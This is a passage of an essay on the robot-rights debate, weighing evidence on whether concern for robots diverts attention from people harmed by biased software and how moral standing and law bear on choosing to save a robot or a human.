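Birhane and van Dijk illustrate the problem with a Starship robot that trapped a wheelchair user in a Pittsburgh street. They say that asking whether such robots have a right to use public space is like protecting the gun instead of the victim. The wheelchair user clearly had the stronger claim, but Birhane and van Dijk name nobody who took the robot's side. The company wanted its robots on the pavement for commercial reasons and did not need a theory of robot rights to put them there.

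*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) has the most relevant figures on whether the debate takes attention from such people. It compares publications on robot rights and the moral status of machines with publications on reducing algorithmic bias, meaning unfair treatment of some groups of people by software. It also counts the research grants and policy documents connected with each.

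| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing algorithmic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Separate grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Grants per publication | 0.143 | 0.434 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

Scholars published slightly more about the status of machines than about bias, but research on bias had about three times as many grants per publication and more than seven times as many policy documents. The difference lasted for most of the period, although the funding rates moved closer together in the final year, when the rate for bias research had fallen from its peak.

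Karthikeyan and Boudourides call this pattern a "blind spot" because so much scholarship concerns hypothetical machines while the documented harm is to people. The term does not fit their findings well. If robot rights were drawing resources away from the victims of biased software, we would expect research on harm to people to have fewer grants and less influence on policy, but it has far more of both. Karthikeyan and Boudourides also describe that research as comparatively underfunded, which their own figures do not support. It is unclear what result would have counted against a blind spot, since fewer grants for bias research would presumably have seemed like stronger evidence of one.

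The publication counts are the critics' best evidence. Biased software already affects who gets a job or goes to prison, while robots that can suffer may never exist, so it is reasonable to think that scholars should write much more about biased software. But the paper does not name the databases or search terms behind the counts. In 2020, Harris and Anthis found only 294 items, about one thirty-third of the paper's count for robot rights. The field has grown since, but the larger count probably includes much work on machine consciousness and moral status in general, a lot of it by people who do not want rights for robots. It might well include papers against robot rights too. The paper's other count may omit research on surveillance and exploited labour, which are among Birhane and van Dijk's main concerns.

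Karthikeyan and Boudourides say that robot rights are a legitimate subject for philosophers and that attention to speculative questions need not displace work on present harm. They say they are concerned with the relative attention each gets, and they do not claim to have shown that concern for robots takes concern away from people.

To test whether work on robots diverts attention from people, researchers would have to follow individual scholars and funders over time. A philosopher who wrote about the robot Pepper might otherwise have written about free will, which would not have helped people rejected by hiring software either. Diversion is more plausible for lawyers, who could easily have worked on discrimination instead. But an interest in robots need not exclude an interest in people. Estrada defends the standing of artificial agents in a paper that begins by condemning facial recognition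 in policing and automated criminal sentencing.

Newspapers and politicians may be easier to distract than scholars. Karthikeyan and Boudourides plausibly suggest that the media prefer stories about sentient machines to stories about unfair credit scores, but they did not measure this. Attention to robots can also help people. Carolyn Marvin's arrest became news partly because it seemed to pit a woman's rights against a robot's, and the coverage brought her complaints about lost jobs and cameras to a national audience.

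### Is concern a fixed sum?

Bryson assumes that what we give to machines we take from people. In an earlier paper, she and Philip Kime applied the same reasoning to art, observing that the resources used to look after the *Mona Lisa* could go to people in need. Estrada replies that art is a good counterexample, because a society that invests in public art may become more cohesive and empathetic. Concern for an artefact might therefore increase people's concern for one another.

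Concern for robots can take money and time away from people, because both are limited. A care home that spends its budget on robots, for example, can afford fewer nurses. Sympathy may not be limited in the same way. Parents who have a second child have less time for the first, but their love for the first does not usually fall by half.

Psychologists have studied this question mainly by asking about animals. In 2014, Kristof Dhont, Gordon Hodson and colleagues found that people who more readily accepted the exploitation of animals also tended to be more prejudiced against ethnic minorities. A general preference for hierarchy between groups largely explained the connection. If caring about animals left people with less concern for humans, we would expect the opposite. But a correlation between attitudes does not show that becoming kinder to animals makes anyone kinder to people.

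A 2010 experiment by Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson comes closer to showing this. People who read that animals are similar to humans saw immigrants as more fully human than people who read that humans are similar to animals did. Those who held this view more strongly also tended to be less prejudiced against immigrants. Both messages describe the same resemblance, but the first raises the status of animals, while the second seems to lower ours.

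This finding gives some support to both sides of the argument about robots. It suggests that widening moral concern need not harm people and may even help them. It also suggests that Birhane and van Dijk are right to worry about how the comparison is made, since telling people that humans are just complicated machines might encourage less generosity than telling them that machines may come to resemble humans. However, the effect might not carry over to robots, because animals can suffer and existing robots probably cannot. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with essays about robots and then measuring attitudes towards immigrants or people with disabilities.

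There is more direct evidence that sympathy for robots can compete with sympathy for people when someone has to choose between them. A team led by the psychologists Sari Nijssen and Markus Paulus asked adults whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot or an obviously mechanical one. *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a press release from Paulus's university, LMU, reports that participants were less willing to sacrifice the robot the more human it seemed. The effect was strongest when a story described the robot as having feelings, and many participants then said they would let the injured people suffer to spare it.

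These answers are alarming, but they do not show that people who like robots generally care less about humans. The dilemma forced participants to choose, so any concern for the robot had to count against the group. Participants also read about the robot's perceptions, experiences and thoughts. If they accepted this, they were deciding what to do about a robot that could feel, rather than one like Pepper. Their answers to a hypothetical question may also be a poor guide to what they would do if they could hear the injured people calling.

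The experiment does show a real danger for manufacturers, who can easily give a robot a sad life story whether or not it feels anything. Paulus concludes that attempts to humanise robots should not go too far, because they could conflict with the robots' purpose of helping us. Schwitzgebel and Garza's emotional alignment policy leads to the same advice.

### Saving a robot or a human

Protecting robots from abuse usually doesn't require choosing between robots and people, because nobody has to suffer for a man to refrain from kicking the robot Pepper. A rescue can force that choice. In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, Mamak (2021) considers what a rescuer who could save only one of them should do under the main theories of moral standing.

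The answer is clearest under the Kantian theory: duties about robots are duties to people, so the rescuer must save the person. The relational approach probably leads to the same answer, since the relationships that matter begin with humans, but Mamak finds it hard to be sure. Coeckelbergh has said that the approach starts from a human point of view without necessarily ranking humans first.

If moral standing depends on a being's properties, a robot with the mind of an insect would have a weaker claim than a human. A robot with a mind like ours would have an equal claim, and always preferring the human might then be discrimination, as Putnam's comparison with skin colour suggests. Mamak also considers robots that surpass us in whatever gives us moral standing, and does not rule out that they should take priority over us.

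Some environmental ethicists also do not automatically put humans first. In 2016, a worker at Cincinnati Zoo shot a gorilla to protect a three-year-old boy who had fallen into its enclosure, and some of these ethicists were not sure this was right. But a gorilla can suffer and belongs to an endangered species, so even someone who doubted the decision to shoot it could save a child from a fire before a mass-produced robot.

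The law gives people priority over animals and machines much more firmly than the philosophers do. The European Convention on Human Rights allows deadly force in a few situations, such as when it is absolutely necessary to defend a person from violence, but none of them involves saving an animal or a machine. Polish law goes further and requires people to rescue each other. Anyone who fails to help a person in immediate danger of death or serious injury can go to prison for up to three years, unless helping would put the rescuer or another person in similar danger.

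In Poland, the general duty to rescue strangers applies even when a rescue would endanger property. In Mamak's example, a man is on fire and a bystander can put out the flames only with her expensive coat. She has to use it, and she would also have to sacrifice a robot, however fond of it she was. Mamak concludes that someone who acted on the answers in Nijssen's experiment, and let people die to spare a robot, would be committing a crime in Poland. Most American states have no such general duty, so a bystander there might do nothing and break no law.

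A rescuer who sincerely mistook the robot for a human would not be guilty in Poland either, because the crime requires intent, but the human would still be dead. Mamak thinks such mistakes are a practical problem for Danaher's ethical behaviourism. If people learn to treat whatever acts like a human as a human, a convincing android could draw a rescuer away from a real person.

In a 2017 paper quoted by Estrada, Bryson and two lawyers say that the law should slightly favour humans when their moral rights conflict with equally weighty moral rights of machines. They accept that this is "speciesism", and Estrada calls it "human supremacy". He fears that any policy that ranks agents by type will also serve people who want to rank other humans, because those in power have often decided who counts as fully human.

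His fear has a historical basis, but the duty to rescue shows that a rule based on type can also protect people. It covers even a stranger whom everybody despises, without requiring him to prove that he is intelligent or lovable before someone pulls him out of a river. A rescuer who had to compare minds or relationships might well leave him there. The rule would be much harder to defend if it excluded a robot that we knew to be our equal, and it would not settle how to treat a robot whose status was in doubt.

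Mamak wants designers to prevent as many of these conflicts as possible. He thinks a ban on humanlike robots, which Bryson's advice would come close to, is unrealistic because people want such robots and some of them are useful. He proposes instead that humanoid robots be recognisable from a distance, perhaps by a light or an object sticking out of the head, because a driver whose brakes have failed has no time to tell robots from people by talking to them. The robots should also send a signal to self-driving cars, which might otherwise classify them as pedestrians because of their shape. He would exempt robots that stay at home, such as sex robots, which a flashing light might make less humanlike.

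These markings would help a driver who might mistake a robot for a person, but they would do little for people like Nijssen's participants, who knew which potential victim was the robot and hesitated anyway. Such people might hesitate less if they knew that the robot's memory was safely stored elsewhere, as Bryson recommended, and that the fire would destroy only a body its owner could replace.
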